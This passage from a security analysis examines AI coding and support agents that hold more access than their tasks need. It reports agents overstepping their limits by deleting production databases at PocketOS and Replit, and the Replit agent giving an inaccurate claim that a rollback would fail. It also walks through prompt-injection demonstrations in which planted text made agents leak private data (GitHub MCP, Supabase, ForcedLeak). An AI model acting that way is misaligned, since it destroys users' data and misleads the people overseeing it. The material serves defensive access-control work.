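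Crane complains that Cursor advertised protection it didn't deliver. Cursor's documentation described guardrails that can stop shell commands from destroying production environments. PocketOS was also using an expensive model and had written safety rules into its project settings, as AI companies advise. Crane also lists earlier failures, including one from December 2025, when a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to restrict what the agent could do. When the data was restored, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

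Cursor's share of the blame is hard to judge because the published accounts don't show whether a guardrail failed or somebody had disabled it. The Daily WTF says Cursor asks for approval before using another company's MCP tools unless the user has put them on a list of allowed tools, and suggests that PocketOS had turned such protections off. Crane's post doesn't give the approval settings. The rule for MCP tools wouldn't have applied anyway, because the agent deleted the volume through a shell command.

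Railway accepts part of the blame. Abdelwahab says its API handled the request as it would one from an automated deployment system, behavior that customers had relied on for years. But he concedes that the form for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to excessive access. In the form that Railway now documents, a user gets an account token by selecting "No workspace". That option gives the most access even though it sounds like it gives the least, which makes it a good example of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by protection that people can't easily use correctly.

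Within minutes of the deletion, Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, who replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves, and Abdelwahab mentions them only for Railway's own agent. Only the API, not those tests, could have restrained another company's agent that had a valid token.

Critics of PocketOS focus on how it stored the token and backed up its data, both of which it controlled. The Daily WTF argues that nobody should store a token in plain text, even one that can only manage web addresses, and that a company shouldn't rely on its hosting provider for its only backups. It also infers from the three-month-old backup that PocketOS had once kept copies elsewhere and then stopped, which is plausible, but neither company confirms it. The article says the token was in source control, the shared store of a project's code,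 while Crane mentions only an unrelated file and Abdelwahab says it was on the user's machine.

Some of Railway's other customers agreed with the criticism and asked for scoped keys in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread started by sungkhum. One person in the thread replied that people who keep production keys out of random files should be fine.

These criticisms are compatible, but different people would have to act on them. Before the incident, PocketOS could have moved the token into a secret store and exported its own backups. It couldn't have created a token limited to web domains, because only Railway could add that option. It's reasonable to expect a company to keep a recent copy of its main database somewhere else, but unfair to expect customers to guard against permissions they don't know a token has.

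### The agent's "confession"

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether environments shared the volume, and hadn't read Railway's documentation. It also said it had violated every principle it had been given. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record".

The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model writes its answer from the text in its context, which by then included the safety rules, the agent's own commands and a question about what had gone wrong. The model would write a plausible apology from that material whether or not the apology described what had led to the request. The Daily WTF makes this point about the list of broken rules, which the model could produce because the rules were in its context. The article also claims that a language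 model can never explain its reasoning, but that is an opinion the argument doesn't need. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* likewise advised caution, because some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

The agent's reply supports these doubts, because it said it had broken a rule that didn't literally apply. The rule it quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. The agent may have been right that the deletion went against the rule's spirit, but its reply also shows how readily it admitted fault. The rule has the usual weakness of a list of forbidden actions, which is that it leaves out whatever its author didn't think of, in this case deleting volumes.

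Parts of the confession could be checked against a log of the session, which would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it. Anything the agent wrote about its plan before the request would also be better evidence than its later explanation, though not proof. Crane published the command and the confession but not the steps between them.

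Fortunately, the choice of safeguards doesn't depend on why the agent acted, because a permission check takes no account of its reasons.

### What Railway changed

Railway's main fix was to make API deletions reversible. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced within about a week that `volumeDelete` now keeps a volume for 48 hours, as the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deleting the backups. These delays would have been enough for PocketOS, which noticed the loss within ten minutes. They help less when nobody notices the loss in time, for example if an agent deletes a rarely used archive at the start of a long weekend.

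The delay may also not cover wiping a volume, which erases its contents and which Railway treats separately from deletion. In May, a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, described the 48-hour window for deleted volumes but apparently offered no such recovery for wiped ones. As of December 2026, Railway's documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway tells Postgres users that these backups don't protect against deletion of the volume itself, and recommends exporting separate copies of the data.

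The token types have changed much less. As of December 2026, Railway's documentation lists the same four levels that Abdelwahab described in April, and customers still can't limit an account, workspace or project token to particular operations. OAuth scopes distinguish viewers, members and administrators, but no scope covers only web domains. Railway advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access. Its newer access groups limit which projects each person can reach, but they don't apply to these tokens.

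Since November, Railway has let workspace administrators see and revoke every workspace token, which previously only the token's creator could do (*Changelog #0315*, 2026). Railway had also cancelled every user session and token on 21 October in response to a separate attack (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026). Any account token that a developer had forgotten in a file before then no longer works, but a new one left there would be just as dangerous.

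In August, a Railway customer, dimau, asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token so that an agent couldn't damage production. The accepted answer was that Railway had none, and that dimau could try using the MCP server and instructing the agent in writing to ask before doing anything destructive, although PocketOS's written rules hadn't stopped its agent in April.

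Railway's later guide to securing a production project recommends using the narrowest token that works and never storing tokens in a code repository. It reserves account tokens for personal scripts on the owner's machine. But coding agents often run on that machine with access to the owner's files, so a developer could follow this advice and still leave the most powerful token where an agent can find it.

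## Other incidents in which an agent held more access than its task needed

Limiting the token to one environment couldn't have saved PocketOS's database, because the work that required the token was also in production. But the same limit would have prevented a deletion nine months earlier at Replit, whose coding agent builds applications that Replit also hosts. Which limit helps depends partly on how the harm happens. Replit's agent made a mistake, but in other cases an agent followed a stranger's instructions, or thieves took an agent's token and never used the agent.

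### Accidents

On 18 July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin posted that Replit's agent, which he was using to build an application, had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied two days later that an "agent in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. SFist (2025) reproduces both posts.

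The agent needed at most the development data, and during the freeze it had no reason to write anything. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. Replit also announced a "planning-only" mode, according to Fortune (2025), so that users who want a freeze no longer have to rely on the agent to obey a request.

Lemkin recovered the data manually, although the agent had told him that a rollback wouldn't work. The Stack called the affair a social media storm in a teacup and criticised him for believing the agent. That is a fair point about the size of the loss, but the agent was still able to write to live data while doing development work.

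Replit now says that its agent can't modify the production database. However, publishing an application applies any structural changes from the development database to production, including deleted columns and tables. An agent's mistake in development can still destroy live data, but only after someone publishes the application.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post from the database software company Prisma, describes several similar deletions. In one, a developer asked an agent to change a single field, and the agent dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed at production. In July 2026, ten minutes into an agent session, another developer found that every table in a production database was empty.

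Madden blames the database tools, some of which include the override option in their warnings. Prisma's latest version has no command for resetting a database. But Madden concedes that a program with the production credentials can bypass any tool by connecting directly to the database, and calls removing those credentials from the agent's reach "the real fix". PocketOS's agent bypassed Railway's safer dashboard in much the same way.

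### Prompt injection

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes an attack on an agent using GitHub's MCP server, Willison's example of the lethal trifecta. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and planted instructions in a public issue. They then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent followed the planted instructions and put private information, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, into a public pull request.

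The agent software requires approval for each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

The coding assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe has the same task and an equally broad token. They conclude that a token with read access to only the public repository would have prevented the attack. The limit to one repository matters most, because an agent without access to the private repositories could not have leaked their contents, even if it could still write. A read-only token for every repository would have blocked the pull request, but the private data would still have entered the model's context, and another tool might have sent it out.

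Such a narrow token may not suit the user's next task, so Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits the agent to one repository per session. Nobody has to name the repository in advance, but the rule blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories. Invariant Labs sells the software that enforces the rule.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added a check for secrets, such as access tokens, in tool calls that involve public repositories. The check inspects what the agent sends but doesn't limit what it can read. It would probably have missed the leak Invariant Labs reported, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

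Supabase, which hosts databases, had a similar problem with its MCP server. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the security company General Analysis's description of a developer asking an agent to list the latest support tickets. The agent connected through a role that bypasses row-level security, the rules that decide which rows of a table each user may see. Hidden instructions in a customer's message could then make the agent copy private data to a place where that customer could read it.

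Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer had reported such a leak and that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that the server in this demonstration was running with higher privileges. Both statements can be true, because row-level security can be in force and still not restrict a role that is exempt from it.

Listing tickets requires permission to read only one table. Supabase recommends a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the private data back into the database, but the agent could still have read every table and sent the data out through any other tool it had. Limiting it to the tickets table would have protected the other tables, but a malicious message could still have targeted other customers' tickets.

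In its reply, Supabase said it planned to add finer token scopes and advised developers never to connect agents directly to production data. It had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model, which reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

### A leak that ordinary scopes would have allowed

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce platform runs agents that work with those records. The security company Noma found a flaw in Agentforce in July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a forum repost of Noma's full report.

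Willison's *ForcedLeak* reports that researchers at Noma demonstrated an attack in which a Salesforce agent leaked data to their own server. The attacker submits an enquiry through a company's public web form, with instructions hidden in the text, and Salesforce stores it as a lead, a record of a possible customer. When an employee later asks the agent about that lead, the agent also collects other leads' email addresses and includes them in a web request to the attacker's server. Salesforce allowed such requests only to approved domains, but the registration of one had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

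The permission check was correct, because the employee was entitled to read the leads. Okta, which sells identity software, points out that Salesforce checked this permission but not the destination of the output. Restricting the agent to sales data, to reading or to one environment would not have stopped the attack, which needed only permission to read leads in production. Limiting the agent to one lead per question would have left it with only the attacker's own record. However, salespeople also ask about many leads at once, and the agent needs wider access to answer those questions.

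Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak by taking back the expired web domain and preventing agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Okta recommends a different control, under which an agent can retrieve only data that everyone who will see its answer is allowed to read. This makes sense in a shared chat channel, where a finance chief's agent might otherwise reveal salaries to junior staff. It might not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the software would have had to detect that someone other than the employee would receive the data.

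### Stolen tokens

Salesloft's Drift is a chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Many customers connected it to their Salesforce records through OAuth. In August 2025, attackers who had breached Salesloft used stolen Drift tokens to export data from those customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The attackers used the tokens directly, so making Drift's model more resistant to prompt injection would not have stopped them.

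Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed report. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it. An attacker used the stolen credential to list the kinds of records in Cloudflare's Salesforce account, count its accounts, contacts and users, and export the text of its support cases in just over three minutes.

Customers had pasted credentials into some of those cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, judged that the attackers mainly wanted to collect credentials. Permission to read support cases therefore gave the attackers a way to obtain further permissions, although a reviewer could easily have approved it as harmless.

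Cloudflare doesn't list which permissions Drift needed. A contact form plausibly has to create cases and look up contacts, but it's hard to see why it would need the text of every old case. Without access to that text, the stolen token would have exposed much less, although the attackers could still have taken any contact details that Drift legitimately used. Short-lived access tokens would have helped less than usual, because the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

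The attackers also took tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read email in a very small number of Google accounts. Larsen and colleagues report that these tokens worked only for accounts connected to Drift, so the attackers couldn't reach anyone else's email at the same companies.

### Which limits would have helped

The table assumes that the agent or attacker had no other credential to fall back on.

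| Case | Access held | Access needed | What happened | Effect of a narrower scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit (accident) | Development and production data | Development data | Agent deleted production data, which the user recovered | An environment limit would have prevented it |
| GitHub MCP (demonstration of prompt injection) | About 40 tools on every repository | Two read-only tools on one repository | Agent published private information | A limit to one repository would have prevented it |
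| Supabase MCP (demonstration of prompt injection) | Every table, exempt from row-level security | Reading support tickets | Agent exposed private data to a customer | A limit to the tickets table would have reduced it |
| ForcedLeak (demonstration of prompt injection) | Leads that the employee could read | The same, for questions about many leads | Agent sent email addresses to the researchers' server | Ordinary scopes would not have stopped it |
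| Drift at Cloudflare (stolen token) | Support cases and other customer records | Probably creating cases and looking up contacts | Attacker exported case text containing 104 API tokens | Excluding old cases would have reduced it |

Domain-level scopes would have helped most in the Drift theft, if Salesforce treated support cases and contacts as separate domains. They would not have helped Lemkin, whose agent was working on the right application but in the wrong environment. Some of these failures can therefore still happen in an application that offers only one kind of limit.

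The cases also differ in who could have set the limit. GitHub offers tokens restricted to chosen repositories, so its users can protect themselves if they accept the inconvenience. Lemkin depended on Replit to separate the databases, and PocketOS depended on Railway to offer a token limited to web domains.

### The limits of incident reports

Three of the five cases in the table are demonstrations that an attack can work, and nobody lost customer data in them. A simple count of incident reports would overstate actual losses because it would include such demonstrations. The AI Incident Database's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), for example, is a copy of Invariant Labs' post.

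Published incidents provide much more evidence about missing limits than about limits that worked, because near misses rarely become public. When a scope blocks a bad request, the service returns an error and usually nobody writes about it. Okta is an exception. The Record reports that Okta saw failed attempts to use a stolen Drift token against its Salesforce account, but Okta disclosed this when other companies were already announcing their losses.

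Most people who write these reports have something to sell or defend. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Invariant Labs recommends monitoring agents as they run, Okta recommends finer authorization and Prisma recommends safer database tools, and each sells what it recommends. Supabase and Replit had customers to reassure. These interests are more reason to doubt their claims about which remedy matters most than to doubt their technical findings. Invariant Labs also published the agent's full session for others to check.

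Attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 after using an internal AI tool to help take over two developers' systems (Constantin, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, 2026). One of Binance's chief executives later said that overly broad access for AI tools may have contributed, but the technical cause was still unsettled (InternetUA, *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ*, 2026). Neither account specifies what the tool was allowed to do, so it's impossible to judge whether a narrower scope would have helped.

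Incidents also can't show how dangerous a given level of access is, because nobody has counted the agents that had the same access and caused no harm. If 100 agents with production credentials delete a database in a year, the yearly risk per agent is 1% with 10,000 such agents and 0.01% with a million.

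## Why older enterprise applications often lack domain-level scopes

PocketOS couldn't limit its token to web domains because Railway offered no such scope. Many older business applications have a similar gap. Their developers built them for people working through a screen and for a few trusted scripts. Several design choices that suited those uses now make it hard to issue a credential limited to one business domain.

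### One database account for the whole application

Databases can give each account its own permissions, such as reading one table and updating another, but business applications often connect through a single account that can access everything. *Diesel* (Finifter, 2011) describes this as the usual design, in which any part of an application can reach the entire database.

PeopleSoft, Oracle's software for staff records and finance, works this way. According to Oracle's *PeopleSoft Authorization IDs*, the system first connects to the database with a "connect ID" that can read only a few sign-in tables. After checking the user's password, it connects again with an "access ID", which typically has every privilege needed to read and change all of a PeopleSoft application's data. O'Reilly's *Database Connectivity* explains that from then on, PeopleSoft's own software handles security instead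 of the database.

Oracle suggests using only one access ID and says that having fewer database accounts usually reduces maintenance. Separate accounts take more work. *Fine-Grained, Language-Based Access Control for Database-Backed Applications* (2019) points out that every application user would need a matching database user, and that giving different parts of the application different privileges would require even more database users.

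Oracle's E-Business Suite is a more surprising case because its data is already divided by domain. The general ledger's tables, for example, belong to their own schema, a named section of the database with its own account. But the application's code runs from a schema called APPS, which has access to all the others. Oracle says this avoids a "spider web" of permissions between products and makes installing and patching faster. Oracle warns customers never to give users direct access to APPS, but Michler (2022) writes in *Creating a Read-Only APPS User* that people who need to query the data can typically do so as the APPS user, and warns that this user can easily "break things".

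An application that uses a single database account can still enforce domain-level scopes by checking a token's scopes before it queries the database. But if one feature omits the check, the database won't block the query.

### Limits that exist only on the screen

Suppose the hotel application hides its "Delete guest" button from receptionists, but the server code behind the button checks only that the caller has logged in. A receptionist who sends the request directly can delete the guest. The missing check may go unnoticed for years if everyone uses the screen, but hiding the button does not restrict an agent that calls the server directly.

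A closely related flaw is common enough that Australian and US security agencies jointly warned about it in 2023. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Preventing web application access control abuse* describes attackers who put another user's identifier into a request and can then read, change or delete data because the server doesn't properly check whether the requester is allowed to.

Auth0, a company that sells identity software, reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) ranked broken access control as the top security risk for web applications in both 2021 and 2025. That category includes much more than hidden buttons, so the ranking doesn't show how common they are. According to SecureFlag's *Why Broken Access Control Remains an Enterprise Risk* (2026), access control flaws persist partly because automated code analysis doesn't reliably find missing authorization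 checks.

E-Business Suite has a milder version of the problem. Its sign-on screen sets up an environment for the user, including personal settings that some database queries depend on. Oracle warns that a program connecting directly to the database may get different rows because the site-wide settings apply instead.

A scope does nothing unless the server checks it. If a vendor's server code has few checks, its developers have to find every operation and add a check to it before the vendor can add a list of scopes to the page where customers create tokens.

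### Roles that rely on human judgement

A company can give people broad roles because it also relies on training and supervision to prevent misuse. The software may let any receptionist refund any booking, while the rule about when to do so exists only in a staff handbook.

In June 2026, hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to add new email addresses to them. SecureFlag reports that the chatbot was authorized to recover accounts but never verified that the person asking was entitled to the account. Removing its permission to change email addresses would have stopped the attack, but might have made the chatbot useless for account recovery. The permission was safe only if whoever held it asked for proof first. Human support staff sometimes fail to ask too, but a company can train them and notice when one handles an unusual number of recoveries.

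A domain-level scope for account recovery would therefore have been too broad. The server needed to require proof of ownership before accepting the new address, whoever sent the request.

### Service accounts that keep growing

An integration connects one application to another, for example to copy bookings into an accounting system, and usually runs as a service account. Convective's *AI Agents Inherit Ten Years of App Permissions. Audit First* describes a service account that the consultancy typically finds in a ten-year-old application, created for one integration and now used by six. Each new integration added permissions, and nobody removed any. Convective also finds OAuth grants to vendors whose contracts ended long ago. It sells this kind of audit and gives no counts of its own, but the pattern is easy to explain. A missing permission causes an error that someone has to fix that day,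 while an unnecessary one causes no visible problem.

Removing permissions later is risky for whoever does it. Convective describes companies that are reasonably afraid to change a working credential because the person who knew what depended on it has left.

Teams also grant overly broad access in newer systems. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad "Reader" role for a trial, then decide it should also fix the problems it reports. Instead of redesigning the role, they grant more access than they intended. Other teams grant an administrator role to get a pilot working and never revisit it.

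### APIs that treat a valid token as enough

Some vendors built their API for deployment scripts or for their own dashboard. Abdelwahab describes Railway's API as one where an authenticated program calls an operation and the operation runs. This suited scripts because a developer had already decided which operations each script would call.

Vendors tend to put protection against mistakes in the interface that people see. Railway's dashboard, for instance, holds changes to a project for the user to review before they take effect. The API behind such a dashboard can keep all-or-nothing access for years, because customers who use the dashboard rarely encounter it.

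### Microsoft Graph and GitHub's `repo` scope

Microsoft Graph is the API that programs use to access an organization's email, calendars and files in Microsoft 365. A program can act for a signed-in user, with no more access than that user has. It can also run without a user, as a nightly job does, using "application permissions" that an administrator approves.

Application permissions cover the whole organization by default. According to Microsoft, an application with `Files.Read.All` can read any file in the organization, and Microsoft's *Limiting application permissions to specific Exchange Online mailboxes using Application Access Policies* explains that `Mail.Read` covers every mailbox. Microsoft (2019) gives the example of Contoso, an imaginary company with thousands of employees, which builds an application that lets customers book appointments with its technicians. The application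 needs only the technicians' calendars, but its permissions give it access to mailboxes across the organization.

Graph has something close to domain-level scopes. It separates mail, calendars and contacts, and reading from writing. Permission to read and write mail doesn't include permission to send it. But Graph lacked a way to limit access to particular resources, such as only the technicians' mailboxes. An older interface, Exchange Web Services, is much coarser, with a single permission called `full_access_as_app` that covers every mailbox.

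SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents, had the same gap. Microsoft's *Controlling app access on a specific SharePoint site collections is now available* (2021) acknowledges that all SharePoint access levels for applications had historically covered the entire organization. Microsoft's *Announcing Public Preview of Role Based Access Control for Applications* (2022) says that organization-wide access in Exchange "leads to over-privileged applications". Microsoft has since added narrower options for both products.

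GitHub's classic `repo` scope has a different weakness, which is that it combines many permissions. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* defines it as full access to public and private repositories, including their code, collaborators and webhooks (automatic messages to other programs). It also lets the holder manage some organization-owned resources, such as projects and team memberships.

According to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*, an OAuth application can't request read-only access to source code. To read even one private repository, it must request the `repo` scope, which lets it change the code and settings of every repository its user can change. Sourcegraph, a code search product, requests `repo` to read repositories. Classic personal access tokens, which developers create for their own scripts, use the same scopes and can last forever.

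GitHub did separate some operations. Deleting a repository requires the `delete_repo` scope, and a service that only reports test results can use `repo:status`, which gives no access to the code. An agent with only the `repo` scope can't delete a repository, but it can overwrite the code.

| Credential or permission, as first designed | Limited by domain | Limited by operation | Limited by resource |
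|---|---|---|---|
| PeopleSoft access ID | No | No | No |
| Exchange Web Services `full_access_as_app` | No | No | No |
| Graph application permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| GitHub `repo` | Partly | Not for code | Only by the user's own access |

### Why vendors leave permissions coarse

Every new feature adds permissions to the catalogue. If the hotel application introduces a loyalty program as a sixth domain, with four operations and two environments, it gains eight permissions. Developers have to name each one, check it on the server, test it and document it, and someone must decide which existing roles and tokens should include it. With a single "full access" scope, they can skip nearly all of this work.

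GitHub's replacement for its classic tokens gives some idea of the work involved. GitHub (2022) introduced more than 50 permissions, most of which a developer can set to no access, read, or read and write. More than two years later, GitHub's *Fine-grained PATs are now generally available* (2025) still listed parts of the API that the new tokens couldn't use, including those for software packages. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* continues to list gaps.

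Narrower defaults can also break customers' integrations. A vendor that removes permissions from existing tokens will stop some nightly jobs, and it may not know which permissions those jobs need until customers complain. GitHub kept its classic tokens working when it introduced narrower ones. Many organizations held back from fully adopting the new tokens, partly because GitHub might still have made breaking changes during the trial period. That risk gave customers who cared most about stability a reason to stay with the broader tokens.

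The benefit of domain-level scopes to the vendor is less obvious, because a product with one scope looks much like a product with fifty in a sales demonstration. Even an attentive customer may have trouble seeing the difference later. GitHub, for example, acknowledged that owners of most organizations could neither see nor control the classic tokens that could access their repositories.

Some buyers do notice, though. Microsoft described narrower access to SharePoint as "one very frequent request" over the previous couple of years. Organizations whose administrators review permission lists can push a large vendor to act, but a small company like PocketOS may discover what a token can do only after something goes wrong. These vendors don't publish what finer permissions cost them or how many sales those permissions bring in, so it's hard to say whether the coarse design was a bad business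 decision.

### Missing scopes and unused scopes

Some very old systems have fine-grained permissions, so age alone doesn't explain coarse ones. SAP's business software can check which company's accounts a user may post to, and IBM's RACF can control access to individual data sets on a mainframe. But these checks apply to the logged-in account, and a common shortcut is to run an integration as one powerful technical user that passes every check.

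Microsoft had already defined many detailed permissions for people in Exchange and SharePoint, but programs couldn't use them. Exchange has had a detailed role system since 2010, but Microsoft didn't extend it to applications until December 2022, as Practical 365's *RBAC for Applications Only for Exchange Online* reports. SharePoint had long-established permissions for individual lists and files, but Microsoft explains that they didn't fit neatly into the scopes model, which has no general scope for changing a single list.

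The excess authority of a credential can therefore have two sources. If N is again the set of permissions that the task needs, and the service can issue credentials with the sets S₁ to Sₖ, the smallest excess on offer is

m = min |Sᵢ \ N|,

where the minimum covers only the sets that contain all of N. If someone issues a credential with the set P, its excess is

|P \ N| = m + (|P \ N| − m).

The first term is the excess caused by missing scopes, which only the vendor can add. The customer could remove the term in brackets today by using scopes the application already offers. If the hotel application offers only the account-wide and production-only tokens, the smallest excess for moving a booking is 17 permissions. A developer who chooses the account-wide token has an excess of 37, of which 17 come from missing scopes and 20 from the choice of token.

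After a vendor adds narrower permissions, an application may still have too much access because nobody has switched to them. Contoso had no way to limit its booking application to the technicians' mailboxes until Microsoft released one in June 2019. If its administrators haven't applied the limit since then, they are responsible for fixing the excess access that remains. Similarly, a developer who needs read-only access to GitHub code can now avoid the `repo` scope by building a GitHub App, a newer kind of integration with finer permissions.

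Administrators can easily miss such changes or apply them incorrectly. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Graph Permissions Pose Questions for Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) notes that Microsoft keeps adding finer permissions, which are useless to administrators who don't know about them. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* warns that an application granted access to a few mailboxes can still access every mailbox if an administrator leaves its old organization-wide permission in place, because the application keeps the access from both grants.

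For the applications described here, the original problem seems to be that they had no domain-level scopes for customers to choose. Even after the scopes are added, somebody still has to find the old credentials, replace them and revoke the broad grants.

### What an agent inherits

Excess permissions pose limited risk in a script that never uses them. For example, a nightly export job may be allowed to delete every record, but if its code contains no delete request, that permission can go unused for years. It becomes a problem mainly if someone steals the token or changes the code. An agent that replaces the script and uses the same credential may try operations the script never called.

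*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an MCP server that was meant only to read data and produce reports, but whose database account had administrative privileges. An ordinary reporting query worked as expected. The researchers then put hostile text into the agent's context, which led it to choose an administrative operation, and the database deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The audit log recorded the deletion as a valid operation by an authenticated account.

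Newer software may also be set up with accounts that have more access than it needs. Ma and colleagues found a public MCP server whose setup instructions recommend a database superuser, although its code reads only three tables of metadata.

An agent that takes over an employee's work lacks some of the limits on the employee, who works at human speed through a screen that hides some operations and usually knows which actions would be outrageous even if the software allows them. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that should issue only small goodwill refunds. The billing system's only scope for making changes is `billing:write`, so the agent gets that. When a user asks for a full refund of a $10,000 order, the access check allows it. Domain-level scopes alone would not prevent this, because `billing:write` already is one. The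 system also needs a limit on the amount, but Auth0 warns that writing every such limit as its own scope would produce far too many scopes.

Abdelwahab adds that a person who makes a serious mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. This is Railway's impression from its own customers, not a measurement, but the difference is real, and the old permissions were designed for human users.

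Controls on the agent software may not cover this inherited access. In September 2026, GitHub let administrators block certain operations or require approval for them in Copilot, its coding assistant. Convective points out that these rules apply to sessions GitHub runs. They don't affect an agent that a company embeds in its own billing service, where it may use a token from 2017.

But Convective goes too far in claiming that such an agent can reach whatever the application can. If the model can only call a tool that runs one fixed query, and can't read the credential or run its own code, the tool limits the agent much as the old script's code limited the script. The agent inherits far more of the application's access when developers give it a general tool such as `execute_sql`, which accepts any database command the model writes. Developers have good reason to choose the general tool, because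 it lets the agent answer questions nobody planned for.

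## How much excess permission deployed systems carry

Incident reports and product documentation show how an agent can end up with too much access, but not how often this happens. Since 2025, researchers have tried to measure the frequency in chatbot connectors, MCP servers and the add-on instructions called agent skills. Their headline figures range from about 10% to over 90%, mostly because the studies count different things.

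### Unused permissions and permissions beyond the declared function

One common measure of excess permission is the number of permissions that a credential carries but doesn't use over some period, such as 90 days. An auditor can work this out from a log of requests. The other measure is the number of permissions that the credential carries but the program's declared function doesn't require. Somebody has to decide what the function needs, but this measure works even before the program has run.

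Suppose the hotel's agent is meant to move and cancel bookings. It can read, update and delete reservations, read rooms, and read payments. For 90 days no guest asks to cancel, and the agent looks up a payment record with every request, although its job doesn't require it. The first measure flags only the permission to delete reservations, which the agent will need as soon as someone cancels, while the second flags only the permission to read payments, which the agent uses every day.

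Neither count measures risk. Both give every permission equal weight, as did the earlier count for moving a booking, and neither includes how likely the agent is to misuse a permission. They also leave out the harm an agent can do with permissions it needs and uses. In the ForcedLeak demonstration, for example, the agent leaked data through access its job required.

### Methods and scopes in ten services

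A customer can't make a token narrower than the service's scopes allow. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of API methods (operations a program can call) with the number of OAuth scopes in ten services, using their public documentation.

| Service | API methods | Scopes |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 79 | 10 |
| Google Calendar | 37 | 17 |
| Google Drive | 58 | 10 |
| Google Storage | 81 | 5 |
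| Slack | 247 | 84 |
| Dropbox | 120 | 13 |
| Outlook | 44 | 8 |
| Outlook Calendar | 51 | 7 |
| Notion | 32 | 7 |
| Zoom | 184 | 47 |

Google Storage has about 16 methods per scope, while Slack has about three. This ratio is only a rough guide to how narrow a token can be, because scopes overlap. Google's services tend to have a few broad scopes with narrower ones beneath them, so a developer with many scopes to choose from can still pick one that is too broad. The ratio also doesn't reflect limits on which resources a scope covers. Two of Google Calendar's read-only scopes cover the same methods, but one applies to public events and the other to events the user owns.

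Some services offer no choice of scope. Rijo (2026) writes in *Least-privilege access* that Google's advertising API has a single OAuth scope, so a tool that only reads reports gets the same grant as one that changes bids. The social network X, by contrast, has separate read and write scopes for its advertising MCP server.

### The ChatGPT and Claude connectors

Zhu and colleagues also audited connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to a user's accounts on other services. They recorded the scopes each connector requested and the actions it offered, then used a solver to find the narrowest set of scopes that would cover those actions. Six of the nine connectors requested more than this minimum.

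| Connector | Methods permitted by the requested scopes | Methods permitted by the narrowest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Google Drive | 27 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Gmail | 32 | 32 |
| Claude, Google Calendar | 15 | 15 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

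(The paper's own table calls the Drive row "Google Storage", but its text discusses Google Drive.)

ChatGPT's Gmail connector had 18 excess methods and its Dropbox connector had 19, but the excesses are not equally serious. The requested Gmail scopes let ChatGPT change and delete email, although the connector was advertised only for reading it. The extra Dropbox access included information about sharing and collaborators. Claude's Drive connector could change and delete files, but only through an optional scope.

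The audit understates the total excess. The 32 methods in the Gmail row are those that the narrowest available scopes permit, and the connector's tools may use far fewer. The audit therefore counts the excess that OpenAI and Anthropic could have avoided by choosing those scopes, but not the excess that remains because Google offers nothing narrower.

ChatGPT's connectors have changed since the audit. OpenAI now lists `gmail.modify` as the scope for Gmail. Notebookcheck reports that this scope lets an application read, write and send email, and rules out only immediate permanent deletion. Drag, a company that sells email software, says in its post *Best ChatGPT Connectors for Email in 2026* that the Gmail connector became able to draft and send messages during 2026, with the user confirming each one. In June, OpenAI added Google Drive actions that need additional scopes, and ChatGPT can now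 create, share and delete files there.

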